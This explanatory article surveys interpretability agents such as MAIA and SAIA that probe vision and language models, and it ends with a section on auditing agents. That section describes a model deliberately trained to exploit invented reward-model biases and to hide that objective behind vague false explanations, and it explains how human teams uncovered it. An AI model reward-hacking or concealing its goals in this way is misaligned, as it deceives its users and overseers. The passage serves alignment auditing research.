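# Interpretability agents built on general multimodal and language models

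## What is an interpretability agent, and what does its general model do?

An interpretability agent is an AI system that investigates another AI model, called the *target model*. It chooses an experiment, runs it on the target and reads the result, then repeats this until it can describe what the target does or how some part of it works. The agent is built around a general-purpose model, the *backbone*, which reads the results, reasons about them and decides on the next step. The backbone can call *tools*, such as an image generator or a program that reads numbers out of the target. A *scaffold* of prompts, code and fixed steps directs how the tools are used.

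Some of these agents explain how a model does an ordinary task. Others, called auditing agents, look for hidden or unwanted behaviour. The three agents in Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) are early examples. Anthropic also calls them "investigator agents".

Such work is needed because developers seldom understand how their AI models do a task. They design the training process, and the network learns its own method. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes trying to understand that method as a form of reverse engineering. Researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and test it. If the test fails, they return to an earlier step. This is slow to do by hand, and demand for it has grown. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains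 that Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its long-term aim of decomposing whole models towards present-day safety work. One reason is that newer models solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the output may miss more.

### The parts of a model and how researchers read them

A neural network passes an input through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron computes a number called its activation, and a model's *activations* are all the numbers it computes internally on the way to an answer. One way to learn what a neuron does is to look at the inputs that raise its activation. In *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022), Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues show a neuron in a scene classifier that responds to patches of grass only when animals are nearby.

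Other neurons are harder to sum up, such as one in the same work that responds to both dog faces and cupcakes. Because many neurons mix unrelated things, researchers look instead for *features*, recognisable properties of the input to which something in the model responds. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives past tense, character names and sentiment as examples. A feature often corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of high and low values across many neurons. In what researchers call superposition, a model may hold more features than it has neurons, provided that only a few are active at any time.

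A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the target model's activations to separate the overlapping features. One layer turns each set of activations into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and another layer rebuilds the original activations from the list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. If an entry rises above zero mostly on text about coffee, a researcher may label it "coffee", but such labels can mislead. The title of *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) comes from such a case. SAEs also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test in which researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with reconstructions from an SAE with 16 million entries. The model then predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power.

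Most language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a set of activations at each token's position, which its components read and add to. Components called MLPs work on one position at a time. An *attention head* carries information between positions by giving each earlier token a weight and copying information from the tokens with high weights.

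A *circuit* is the subset of a model's components that together produce a particular behaviour. The best-known one completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right answer is Mary. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) lists 18 attention heads in this circuit for GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019. Some heads detect that John occurs twice. Others use that signal to steer a group of late heads, called name movers, away from John. The name movers attend to Mary and copy her name to the end of the sentence.

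To find out what a head like this contributes, researchers can ask which words its output favours. That is the job of the *logit lens*. A language model ends its work by multiplying its last activations by a matrix that gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The logit lens applies the same step early, to an activation h from the middle of the model:

p = softmax(W_U · LN(h))

Here LN rescales the activation, W_U is the scoring matrix, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. For head 9.9, a name mover in layer 9 of GPT-2 small, the name that the head attends to often gets a probability above 0.9. The method shows only the activation's direct effect on the word scores and misses its effects through later layers.

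*Activation patching* tests how a component affects the model's output. A researcher runs the model on "the capital of France is" and replaces one component's activation with the value it had on "the capital of Italy is". If the output moves from Paris towards Rome, the component carries information about which country the prompt names. The swap cannot detect information that both prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city. *Ablation* is less precise and removes the activation, often by setting it to zero. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, a feature is scientifically useful only when its label is accompanied by this sort of causal validation.

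### From one-pass labels to experiments

Early automation concentrated on describing the parts. In 2022 Hernandez and colleagues built MILAN, which labels neurons in vision models. For each neuron, a program collects the 15 images that activate it most and marks the regions responsible. MILAN then searches for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where E is the set of marked regions. The term p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe those regions as d. The term p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron at all, and subtracting it penalises vague descriptions; the researchers set λ to 0.2, which keeps the penalty mild. An image captioner and a small language model supply the two probabilities. Both learned from 60,000 descriptions by paid annotators, three for each of 20,000 neurons.

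A year later, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4, a general model, for a similar job with text instead of images. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) summarise the method in *Automated Interpretability*. An explainer model receives a stretch of text with a neuron's activation on each token and writes a short account of what the neuron fires on. A model then predicts the activations from that account alone, and the score rises with the match between predicted and real values. OpenAI, where the team worked, published explanations for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2. Most scored poorly, and a little over 1,000 reached 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match.

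Both are one-pass systems, in which a model sees a fixed set of results once and writes an explanation without further experiments. A plausible label can be wrong without the procedure exposing it. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested the GPT-4 labels by checking whether a neuron fires on all and only the text that its label describes, and whether intervening on the neuron changes how the model handles that concept. Even for the most confident labels, error rates were high and the interventions had little or no such effect. The choice of examples can mislead too. Sharkey and colleagues point to work on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators found very different meanings in the same direction depending on which dataset the examples came from.

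The OpenAI team had already partly addressed this problem by having GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples and revise its explanation based on how the neuron responded to them, which raised scores. The team wrote that it would ultimately like models to form, test and revise hypotheses as a human researcher does. MIT CSAIL's *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that studies vision models this way, designing and running its own experiments.

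### One agent at work

Haklay and colleagues print excerpts from an agent's investigation of head 9.9 that show how the loop works. The agent's backbone is Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It receives the head's number, a set of sentences of the Mary-and-John type, a description of its tools, and initial results (attention weights and logit-lens readings) for ten of the sentences.

The agent starts with the head's weights, such as 0.81 on Joseph when Gregory is the giver and 0.87 on Ryan when Kenneth is. From these it writes five rival hypotheses. For example, the head might pick out the recipient after verbs of giving, whoever is not acting regardless of the verb, or just a name at a certain place early in the sentence. The agent designs experiments to separate these hypotheses and states a purpose for each. One test sentence, "Sarah and Michael went to the park. Sarah talked to", involves no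 giving. Others swap the order of the names or add a third person, and a patching experiment gives the head an activation from a sentence in which it attends to someone else. Ordinary software runs the experiments and returns the results, and the cycle repeats. Once the agent judges that its hypothesis holds, it stops calling tools and writes a report. The process took an average of 4.5 rounds and 14.2 tool calls across all the components in the study.

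According to the report on head 9.9, the head picks out the human recipient of an action. Ablating it lowers the probability of the right name by 0.08 to 0.16, and it does not respond to companies as it does to people. These claims refer to experiments, but the report's remark that this specialisation makes evolutionary sense is speculation. Claude Opus 4.1 could also list this circuit's heads and their roles from memory, without any tools, so the run illustrates the procedure well but is weak evidence that the agent can find something nobody knew.

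Other agents vary the cycle. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) introduces HYVE, an agent with a separate observation stage before it may propose a hypothesis. Its test plan must state which result would refute the hypothesis. A refuted hypothesis goes back into the prompt, so the next attempt starts from what the agent has ruled out.

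### The six jobs

An agent's work breaks down into six jobs, and the general model does not do all of them.

| Job | In the run on head 9.9 | Who usually does it |
|---|---|---|
| Making test inputs | Sentences with other verbs, swapped names or three people | The backbone writes text; image tools make pictures to its instructions |
| Measuring or intervening on the target | Attention weights, logit lens, patching | Ordinary code |
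| Describing results | Turning the weights into "attends to the person who is not giving" | The backbone, sometimes with help from a captioning tool |
| Proposing hypotheses | Five rival accounts of the head | The backbone |
| Choosing and coding the next experiment | Tool calls, each with a stated purpose | The backbone |
| Judging and reporting | Deciding that the evidence suffices and writing the report | The backbone |

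The split between backbone and tools is easiest to see in agents for vision models, where the backbone delegates more. SAIA, the agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025), follows MAIA's design. It has tools that generate images, edit them, summarise what a set of images has in common, and describe the region that activates a unit. The backbone can be replaced, and SAIA's developers used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the version of GPT-4 in MAIA's original code.

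The jobs also require different abilities. Khan and colleagues ran HYVE with four backbones on 84 small transformers. Each transformer implements a short program written by a person, so its circuit was known in advance. The stronger backbones usually formed hypotheses that fitted the observations. Failures tended to come later, from incomplete test plans, code that crashed and hypotheses that the agent never resolved. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 per cent of its code runs finished without an error, compared with 93 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Since a backbone can be good at one job and poor at the next, it makes sense to consider separately what sort of model each job needs.

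In this literature, judging can also mean grading an agent's reports. Researchers with hundreds of free-text reports to grade commonly have another language model compare each one with a reference answer, a method called *language model as judge*. In Haklay and colleagues' study, GPT-5 matched each of the agent's explanations to one of the descriptions that human experts had published. Khan and colleagues used two judges, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and kept the lower of their scores, partly because language models tend to favour their own writing and both judges were also among the backbone models being tested. They then compared the judges with two human raters on 68 descriptions of components. The judges' scores agreed with the human ones at a Cohen's kappa of 0.76, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and the two humans agreed with each other at 0.83. This makes the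 practice a serviceable substitute for human grading when there is a correct answer to compare with, but there is no such answer when an agent looks for unknown behaviour in a real model.

### What it would mean to need a general model

The *general-model requirement* is the claim that automated investigation of models works well only with a broad general-purpose model. It matters to people who hope that narrow AI could do safety research, because interpretability has unusually well-defined steps, and if narrow tools cannot manage those, they are unlikely to do well in less structured research. General models have begun to do safety research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, report that agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 devised better training methods against problems such as deception than 28 experienced researchers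 did in up to eight hours each.

The requirement comes in three versions. In the *breadth version*, at least one of the six jobs needs broad knowledge and open-ended language. The run on head 9.9 suggests why someone might believe this. To guess that the head tracks recipients, and to think of replacing people with companies, the agent needed some knowledge of giving, names and grammar. Another target might require knowledge of chemistry or slang. Open-ended wording alone does not require a general model. Older labelling programs chose from fixed lists of concepts, which had no good entry for a neuron that responds to splashes of water, but MILAN could describe that neuron without being a general model.

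The *single-model version* is the stronger claim that one model must do all the jobs that call for a learned model, because results are worse when separate specialists divide the work. A modular design does not by itself refute this claim, since different modules can use the same model. In the system described in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026), a directing model sends work to one module that finds features and another that explains them, but the explaining module by default calls the same language model as the director.

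In the *frontier version*, the general model must also be close to the strongest available, but people also run these loops on smaller models. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes a shortened MAIA prompt for vision-language models that run locally with limited room for text. The agent should run small experiments, with one to three prompts or edits at a time, and must conclude after 25 rounds. Whether its explanations are as good as those from stronger models needs to be measured.

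Suppose a modest general model proposed the hypotheses, narrow tools did everything else, and the results matched those of the best agents. The single-model and frontier versions would then be false, but the breadth version would be unaffected.

A model is narrow in function if it does one bounded job, and narrow in origin if its training never covered much more than that job. MILAN's captioner, which learned its descriptions from a dataset made for the purpose, is narrow in both ways. The natural language autoencoders in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) are narrow only in function. One half turns a target model's activations into a text description and the other turns the description back into activations, but both start as copies of the target, which is a broad language model. Transluce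 announces specialised "Oversight Foundation Models" on its *Research* page, for testing other models and answering questions about their behaviour. "Specialised" here also refers to the models' job rather than their starting point.

According to *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate neuron descriptions, MILAN's dependence on its own labelled dataset limits its use on other tasks. Hernandez and colleagues' results partly support this. They scored MILAN's labels by their similarity to human ones. The scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.52 on held-out neurons from networks it had trained on, and from 0.27 to 0.35 when the architecture, dataset or task was new. Much of its performance therefore carried over, but it could still fail on unfamiliar concepts, and in one case it labelled brass instruments as noodle dishes. A specialist fine-tuned from a general model would probably avoid that mistake,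 because its earlier training would already have included trumpets. For the same reason, its success would not be evidence against the breadth version.

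## How does MAIA investigate a vision model?

MIT CSAIL released MAIA in April 2024, two years after MILAN. MILAN could describe only the images that a fixed program selected. MAIA uses a general model with no special training for this work, and the model chooses which images to look at next. The laboratory had tried a similar agent in 2023, but it could explore only through text.

### The library and the loop

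MAIA is built on GPT-4V, the version of OpenAI's GPT-4 that accepts images. The model receives a task, such as describing what activates unit 122 in layer 4 of an image classifier, and the manual for a small Python library. It writes each experiment as a program that calls this library.

The library's System class gives the agent access to the target model. The agent passes it a list of images and gets back the neuron's activation on each, along with a copy of each image darkened everywhere except the region that activated the neuron. The Tools class contains the other functions. One runs the neuron over the validation images of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and returns the 15 that activate it most. Another generates images from written prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5. A third uses InstructPix2Pix to edit an image according to a written instruction, so the agent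 can change one thing in a scene and see whether the activation changes too.

A model that has just proposed a hypothesis may interpret ambiguous images as supporting it. To reduce this risk, MAIA can show the images to a fresh instance of GPT-4V that has no information about the investigation. This instance describes the highlighted regions or identifies what a group of images has in common. MIT CSAIL observed that MAIA used these functions when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated. MAIA could therefore skip this blind check when a hypothesis seemed to be succeeding. The last function writes results to a log. MAIA chooses what to log, and later experiments can use only the logged results.

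In each round, GPT-4V writes one Python function, and an interpreter runs it and returns the resulting numbers and images to GPT-4V. The agent is instructed to summarize what the activating images have in common, list several hypotheses, some general and some very specific, and write code that tests all of them. It should stop only when it has proved or disproved every hypothesis. The final answer is a full description and a short label, with "OR" between the concepts if the neuron responds to more than one.

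### From photographs to a label

One of MIT CSAIL's examples, a neuron that seems to respond to bow ties, shows what each tool contributes. MAIA usually starts with the 15 photographs. Photographs of bow ties also tend to contain collars, dark suits and adult men, so several hypotheses fit them. MAIA then generates one picture of a bow tie on a pet and another of a bow tie on a child. If the neuron fires on both, it doesn't depend on the man or the suit. To test whether it depends on the bow tie, the agent can replace the bow tie in one of the pictures with a plain shirt and compare the two activations. A large drop would justify the label "bow ties". If the activation didn't drop, the agent would return to its list of hypotheses.

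Some questions of this kind can't be answered by sorting photographs, because the necessary images do not exist. In another experiment, MAIA put antelope horns on a horse, which separates the horns from the animal that normally has them.

### How well the labels predicted real neurons

MIT CSAIL tested MAIA on 100 randomly chosen units in each of three vision models: ResNet-152, an image classifier; DINO, a vision transformer that learned from images without labels; and CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions (MAIA studied only the half that processes pictures). MILAN labelled the same units, and eight interpretability researchers labelled a quarter of them by writing their own programs with MAIA's library and instructions. The researchers needed a median of seven interactions per neuron, and up to 39 for the hard ones.

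Real neurons have no known correct label, so the test measured how well each label predicted the neuron's behaviour on new images. In the conference version of MIT CSAIL's paper, GPT-4 wrote 14 prompts for each label, seven for images that ought to activate the neuron and seven for unrelated images. The prompts for the labels from all three sources formed one pool of 42. A second instance of GPT-4 then picked from this pool the seven prompts that best fitted each label and the seven that fitted it least. An image generator made images from the prompts, and the researchers averaged the neuron's activations on them.

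Pooling the prompts makes the test stricter. Suppose a neuron responds to both trains and dogs, but one label mentions only trains. Images generated from a rival label's dog prompts can then be classed as not matching the trains-only label. They still activate the neuron, which shows that the label is incomplete.

The preprint gives these average activations on the images that fitted each label:

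| Target model | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts (a quarter of the units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 | 3.50 | 4.15 |
| DINO | 1.03 | 1.93 | 1.97 |
| CLIP | 2.79 | 3.41 | 3.29 |

Activation scales differ between models, so figures are comparable only within a row. MAIA beat MILAN on all three models and came close to the experts on two. Its advantage over MILAN came mostly in the later layers. In the last stage of ResNet-152, MAIA scored 7.10 and MILAN 5.41, but in the first layer they were almost level at 7.28 and 7.23. In the third of the network's four stages, both scored 1.28 while the experts reached 2.59, so MAIA's experiments missed something there, unless the experts' smaller sample contained easier neurons.

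The test ranks the labels but is a much weaker measure of how accurate each one is, because the test prompts come from the labels being compared. If all three sources miss something that a neuron responds to, the prompts probably won't reveal it.

### Neurons with known answers

To test MAIA against known answers, the researchers built 85 *synthetic neurons*, programs that imitate neurons and respond to known concepts. A text-guided object detector called Grounded DINO detects a concept such as "stripes", a second model outlines the matching region, and the detector's confidence serves as the activation. MAIA investigates these programs with the same functions it uses on real neurons. Some synthetic neurons respond to one concept, some to either of two, such as trains or instruments, and some to a concept only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash.

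Paid workers then saw the true concept beside two labels from different sources and chose the label that matched it better. Ten workers judged each comparison. They preferred MAIA's label to MILAN's in 73 per cent of trials and the human experts' label to MILAN's in 83 per cent. They preferred MAIA's label to the experts' in 53 per cent, but the experts' wider margin over MILAN suggests that MAIA and the experts performed about equally well. The concepts came from MILAN's training annotations, so any effect of this overlap should have favoured MILAN.

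These neurons are easier to interpret than many real ones. They cover only concepts that the detector could find reliably. The method cannot imitate a neuron that detects edges, or one that responds to the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres.

### Finding features that a classifier should ignore

A more practical experiment tested whether MAIA's findings could improve a model. A *spurious feature* is a property that is correlated with the right answer in the training data but is otherwise unrelated to it. The Spawrious dataset contains artificial pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed tends to appear against a particular background, such as snow or jungle, and the test pictures change the pairings. ResNet-18, a small classifier, learned to rely partly on the backgrounds and scored 0.731 on the test pictures.

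The classifier's final layer has 512 units. The researchers first cut these to the 50 most informative with an ℓ1 penalty, which pushes most of a model's weights to zero. MAIA then investigated each of the 50, labeling a unit "selective" if it responded to one breed in every setting and "spurious" otherwise. It kept 22 units. A simple new classifier using only those 22 reached an accuracy of 0.837, even though it learned from pictures with the same skewed backgrounds.

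| Units | How they were chosen | Balanced data used | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | Original model | No | 0.731 |
| 50 | ℓ1 penalty | No | 0.779 |
| 22 | At random from the 50 | No | 0.705 |
| 22 | ℓ1 penalty | No | 0.757 |
| 22 | MAIA, from the 50 | No | 0.837 |
| 147 | ℓ1 penalty | Yes | 0.830 |
| 22 | ℓ1 penalty | Yes | 0.865 |

Using fewer units does not explain the gain, since 22 units chosen by the penalty or at random did much worse. The last two rows show that the ℓ1 penalty, with no agent, does about as well as MAIA or better when given 320 pictures in which breeds and backgrounds are evenly mixed. MAIA is therefore most useful when nobody has such a sample, or when nobody knows which property to balance.

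The agent also had help from its instructions and its image generator. The instructions listed the four breeds and the five settings, defined any dependence on things other than the dog as spurious, and told the agent to choose "spurious" when in doubt. They did not specify which background went with which breed. Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced the dataset's images, and MAIA used version 1.5 to make its test images, so the test images probably resembled the classifier's training data. Someone auditing a real medical or traffic model would seldom have an image generator that well matched to the training data.

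MIT CSAIL also used MAIA to study whole ImageNet classes, looking for settings in which ResNet-152 gives an object a lower score. This work was exploratory and found only broad categories of failure.

### Did the tools or the backbone hold MAIA back?

The researchers removed or replaced tools and repeated the prediction test on the quarter of the neurons that the experts had labelled. Removing either the real photographs or the generated images lowered average accuracy, so each source gave the agent information that the other lacked. With only photographs, the labels scored 3.53 on ResNet-152, 1.48 on DINO and 2.34 on CLIP, compared with 3.56, 1.98 and 3.62 with Stable Diffusion. Generated images therefore made almost no difference for ResNet-152 but a large difference for CLIP.

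When DALL-E 3, a stronger image generator, replaced Stable Diffusion, the score rose from 3.56 to 4.64 on ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 on CLIP, but fell from 1.98 to 1.88 on DINO. MIT CSAIL concluded that the quality of MAIA's tools might limit it more than its ability to use them does. If so, a better specialized tool could improve an agent without any change to the general model.

Two things weaken that conclusion. According to the conference version, DALL-E 3 also generated the test images. Labels that MAIA formed from DALL-E 3 images may have fitted other DALL-E 3 images especially well, which would inflate the gain. The researchers also didn't vary the backbone in this experiment, so a stronger one might have helped just as much.

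Some of MAIA's recorded failures come from its tools. InstructPix2Pix has trouble with unusual changes, such as turning a person into a vase, and with instructions that refer to an object's position relative to others. It also handles removals badly, so the agent has to write "replace the bowtie with a plain shirt" instead of "remove the bowtie". Stable Diffusion tends to attach a property to the wrong object. A faulty image does more harm than a missing one because the agent may take the neuron's response to it as the result of the planned experiment.

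Other errors came from the backbone's reasoning. In one run, MAIA generated a single underwater image that activated the neuron more than any of the photographs had. It then stopped testing and returned a label specific to that image. The developers call this confirmation bias, and they also found that MAIA drew conclusions from small samples. The prompt may have contributed, because it told the agent to revise its hypotheses only when an image produced a higher activation than earlier experiments had. A low activation on an image that should excite the neuron is often the best evidence against a hypothesis, but this rule gave the agent no reason to act on it.

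For these reasons, MIT CSAIL recommended human supervision. It also warned that a model may have problems even if MAIA finds none.

### SAIA: testing a conclusion before accepting it

MAIA's scores reflect the 2022 and 2023 models it was built from, and the system now matters mostly for its design, which others have adopted. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* applies the same cycle of hypothesis and test to features in language models and improves on one-pass explanations. MAIA's direct successor for vision models is SAIA, which a team including three of MAIA's developers published in October 2025.

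SAIA looks for what its developers call *attribute reliance*. Given a classifier and an object, it tries to discover which other properties of the picture raise the score, for example whether a vase detector depends on flowers in the vase. MAIA stops when its backbone judges that a hypothesis holds. At that point SAIA starts a second stage, called self-reflection:

1. A separate language model reads the conclusion and writes ten prompts for images that should score high and ten for images that should score low. All twenty contain the object, and the suspected attribute appears only in the first ten.
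2. An image generator draws the pictures and the classifier scores them.
3. If the average scores of the two groups are far enough apart, SAIA accepts the conclusion and stops.
4. Otherwise the backbone receives all twenty pictures with their scores, along with the ten real photographs that the classifier scores highest. It looks for what the high-scoring pictures share, writes new hypotheses and begins another round of experiments.

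SAIA can check its conclusions without being given the right answer. In one run it concluded that a teddy-bear detector favoured educational settings. The detector's scores on new pictures did not separate educational settings from others and were highest where a child was interacting with the bear, so the agent narrowed its hypothesis accordingly. The prompt for this stage attributes the failed conclusion to "a fellow scientist", perhaps to make the backbone model more likely to abandon it. Most runs end after two to four rounds. The limit is ten, and a ten-round run costs about three dollars.

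### What SAIA found in models with planted reliance

The developers tested SAIA on 130 artificial classifiers, which work rather like MAIA's synthetic neurons. Each classifier was built to rely on a particular attribute, and the set covers 18 kinds of reliance. A detector first looks for the object, such as a bird. If there is none, the classifier returns a low random score. If there is one, a second model checks for the attribute, such as a beach in the background. The classifier gives its full score when the attribute is present and a score reduced by an amount the researchers set when it is not. Some classifiers reverse a stereotype, such as an apron detector that responds more strongly when a man is wearing the apron.

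To score an explanation, the researchers again generated ten images that should score high and ten that should score low, then counted how often the classifier's scores matched these predictions. SAIA's scores rose over successive rounds of reflection and ended above those of a MILAN-style system, a MAIA-style agent with the same backbone and tools, and the best of ten independent runs of that agent. The last comparison is the most informative because, without it, the gain could be explained by extra computation alone.

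This measure favours SAIA, which uses almost the same test to decide when to stop. In a more independent test, GPT-4 compared two explanations with the known answer, the planted reliance, and chose the closer one. When the reliance was strong, it chose SAIA's explanation over each of the three alternatives about 60 per cent of the time. Reflection therefore helped, but less than the rising scores might suggest.

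SAIA did worse on the classifiers that reversed a stereotype, though reflection improved its results there too. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* attributes the gap to the backbone, whose assumptions about the world probably narrow the hypotheses it proposes. This result suggests that the broad knowledge that helps an agent make plausible guesses can also lead it to overlook implausible ones that are true.

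Ten further classifiers each relied on two attributes. Five needed both, such as a bench detector that required a wooden bench on a beach. SAIA found both attributes in four of these five, while the MAIA-style agent never found both. For the other five, either attribute was enough, and SAIA found both in only one case. For the bench detector in this group, SAIA reported a preference for traditional park benches with backrests in natural settings, probably because such benches are often wooden. Once one sufficient attribute explains the scores, the agent has little reason to look for another. The sample is small, but the same problem is likely with any model that has two separate faults.

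### Bad images and real models

SAIA's developers also tested it with a faulty image generator. In half of the calls, they replaced SAIA's prompt with an empty one, which produced unrelated pictures. SAIA detected the problem in 80 per cent of the corrupted trials, and then ignored the bad images or changed its method. For example, when the generator failed to follow a prompt, SAIA often edited a real photograph instead. In another test, SAIA examined a tie detector that relied on the presence of a man. The researchers varied how often the generator drew "a person" as a man, from never to always. SAIA found the reliance every time, but it took more rounds when most of the pictures showed men, because it had few pictures without a man for comparison.

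These results complicate MIT CSAIL's earlier view that the tools were the bottleneck. A backbone model that recognises a failed image can make up for some of a tool's weakness, so how good the tools need to be depends on how well the model checks their output.

Applied to two widely used models, SAIA reported that CLIP relies on classrooms to recognise teachers and on traditional laboratories to recognise scientists. It also found that YOLOv8, an object detector for driving scenes, gives higher scores to pedestrians near crosswalks and to cyclists seen from behind or at an angle. The developers then checked five such findings on real photographs with and without the attribute. Scores were lower without the attribute in all five cases, but the size of the drop varied. YOLOv8's average pedestrian score fell from 0.49 to 0.07, a serious weakness for driving. CLIP's score fell only from 0.25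 to 0.23 for teachers and from 0.21 to 0.20 for wine glasses. These two gaps had been 0.05 and 0.06 on generated images, so the generated images exaggerated the effect for CLIP.

### A MAIA that runs on local models

*AnyBottle*, published in October 2026, uses MAIA as a component in building image classifiers that base each decision only on a limited set of concepts people can inspect. The concepts come from a sparse autoencoder with 8,192 entries. For each task, a selection procedure keeps only the useful ones, from 34 for a simple ten-class problem to 447 for skin lesions, and MAIA then names them. Running an agent on all 8,192 entries would cost too much, but a few dozen are affordable.

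The agent is OpenMAIA, an open-source version of MAIA. Its backbone is Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, a vision-language model with about eight billion parameters. The same model describes the images, and FLUX models, compressed to save memory, generate and edit them. The whole system can run on a laboratory's own machines, without the fees and rate limits that MAIA's developers complained of.

The procedure changes when the agent has to fit into a small model's context window of 32,000 tokens. The original MAIA looks at its 15 photographs directly, but here the backbone reads a short text summary of the top four, because the images would take up too much room. It may also answer immediately if that evidence seems decisive, which reduces the run to one-pass labelling. Other instructions are more demanding than the original ones. The agent has to work out whether the concept depends on shape, texture,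 colour, one part of an object or the background, and give its confidence from 0 to 100. It is also told repeatedly not to use the dogs and cats in the manual's code examples as evidence, a warning that GPT-4V did not receive.

Nobody has yet measured how good the resulting names are. *AnyBottle* scores how consistent the images behind each concept are, but a consistent concept can still have the wrong name. Many of the printed names seem apt, such as "erect pointed animal ear at top of head" for a concept from a set of dog breeds. Another name, "gas-station fuel nozzle / car fuel-filler inlet", is probably wrong, because several of the images that activate the concept appear to show chainsaw handles. The concept seems to be any gripped mechanical handle, so the agent chose a name more specific than the evidence allowed. MAIA made the same kind of error with the underwater image.

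## How do auditing agents look for hidden behaviour in a language model?

MAIA and SAIA start with a specific question, such as what a particular unit responds to. But someone auditing a language model for hidden behaviour may not know what to look for or whether there is anything to find, and the model may have learned not to reveal such behaviour. It is also hard to tell when an audit has failed, because an auditor who misses a fault reports the same result as one who examines a model without faults. Researchers address this with an *auditing game*, in which one group trains a fault into a model and another group, which knows nothing about the training, tries to find it. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game for human teams that the company later used to test its first auditing agents.

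### A model with a secret

The fault in this game concerned reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots. The chatbot learns to write responses that get high scores from a *reward model*, a second model that imitates human judgement. If the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the chatbot can learn to exploit them instead of doing what people want.

The researchers invented 52 biases for reward models, such as giving high scores to recipes with chocolate in them, even when the dish is an omelette. They trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on model-written documents that presented all 52 as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited biases that it had only read about. The only thing the biases had in common was that reward models supposedly favoured them, so the researchers concluded that the model had acquired a general objective of doing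 whatever it believed reward models would rate highly.

At first the model readily admitted this, which would have made the audit too easy, so the researchers also trained it never to reveal its reasons. They did this in part by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions. When asked why it had put chocolate in a sushi recipe, the model then replied vaguely that chocolate adds depth of flavour.

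### How three of the four human teams found it

Four teams received the model, and three also received a representative sample of its training data. After a period of open investigation, the organisers told them about one of the 52 behaviours. Each team had to explain what caused that behaviour and list all the model's other behaviours that had the same cause.

The teams began by chatting with the model and listing its many oddities. When they asked it to rate its own character, it gave itself 8.5 out of 10 for sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. They also used *prefilling*, in which the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues. When the auditors began a private note about what not to mention, the model sometimes went on to mention reward models.

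Three teams gave the right answer, while the team without the training data failed. The key step was finding the small set of training documents that described the biases. After that, a team could read the full list or ask the model for all its information on the subject.

The best team found the documents after one researcher worked with a sparse autoencoder for 90 minutes. The team gave the model prompts such as "The assistant is an AI model with potentially concerning behaviors" and looked through the features they activated. One feature responded most strongly to training text about reward-model biases.

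The autoencoder might have connected the prompt to the documents only because both are about AI systems behaving in unintended ways, although it seemed at first to have exposed knowledge that the model was concealing. The researchers checked this with *semantic search*, which ranks documents by how close their meaning is to a query and needs no access to the model under audit. With the same prompt as the query, it found the documents equally well.

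The autoencoder did better when the auditor knew only a symptom. A search for the text of a chocolate omelette recipe returns other recipes. But the features active while the model writes that recipe include some about reward-model biases as well as the expected ones about cooking. The researchers switched the bias features on and off and established that they were a cause of the model adding chocolate. Reading activations can therefore connect an odd behaviour to a cause the auditor has not thought of. Newer tools such as natural language autoencoders are designed to provide the same sort of evidence in plain words.

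Another technique needed neither training data nor activations. The model had learned to hide its objective when writing the assistant's turns, but it had not been trained to do so when writing the user's. When the researchers had it write both sides of a conversation, the user's turns sometimes contained a question that exposed the assistant's objective.

Anthropic warned against drawing strong conclusions from the teams' relative performance, since there were only four teams and one model. The game was also unusually favourable to anyone who could search the data, because a few documents explained the whole fault. Undesirable behaviour in a real model may not be traceable to a few documents.

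### The investigator agent

A person can play this auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Expert auditors are also scarce and differ in skill. Researchers can rerun an agent from scratch as often as they like, so they can measure how much a tool helps by comparing the agent's success rate with and without it. Anthropic's three agents, introduced in July 2025, were meant to allow such comparisons and to save researchers time as the number of models to audit grew. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) later made such comparisons across 56 models.

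The first agent, the investigator, does the same open-ended work as the human teams. It can chat with the target, analyse the training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, those tools suggested that the target recommended bottled water too often. The agent checked and found that it did.

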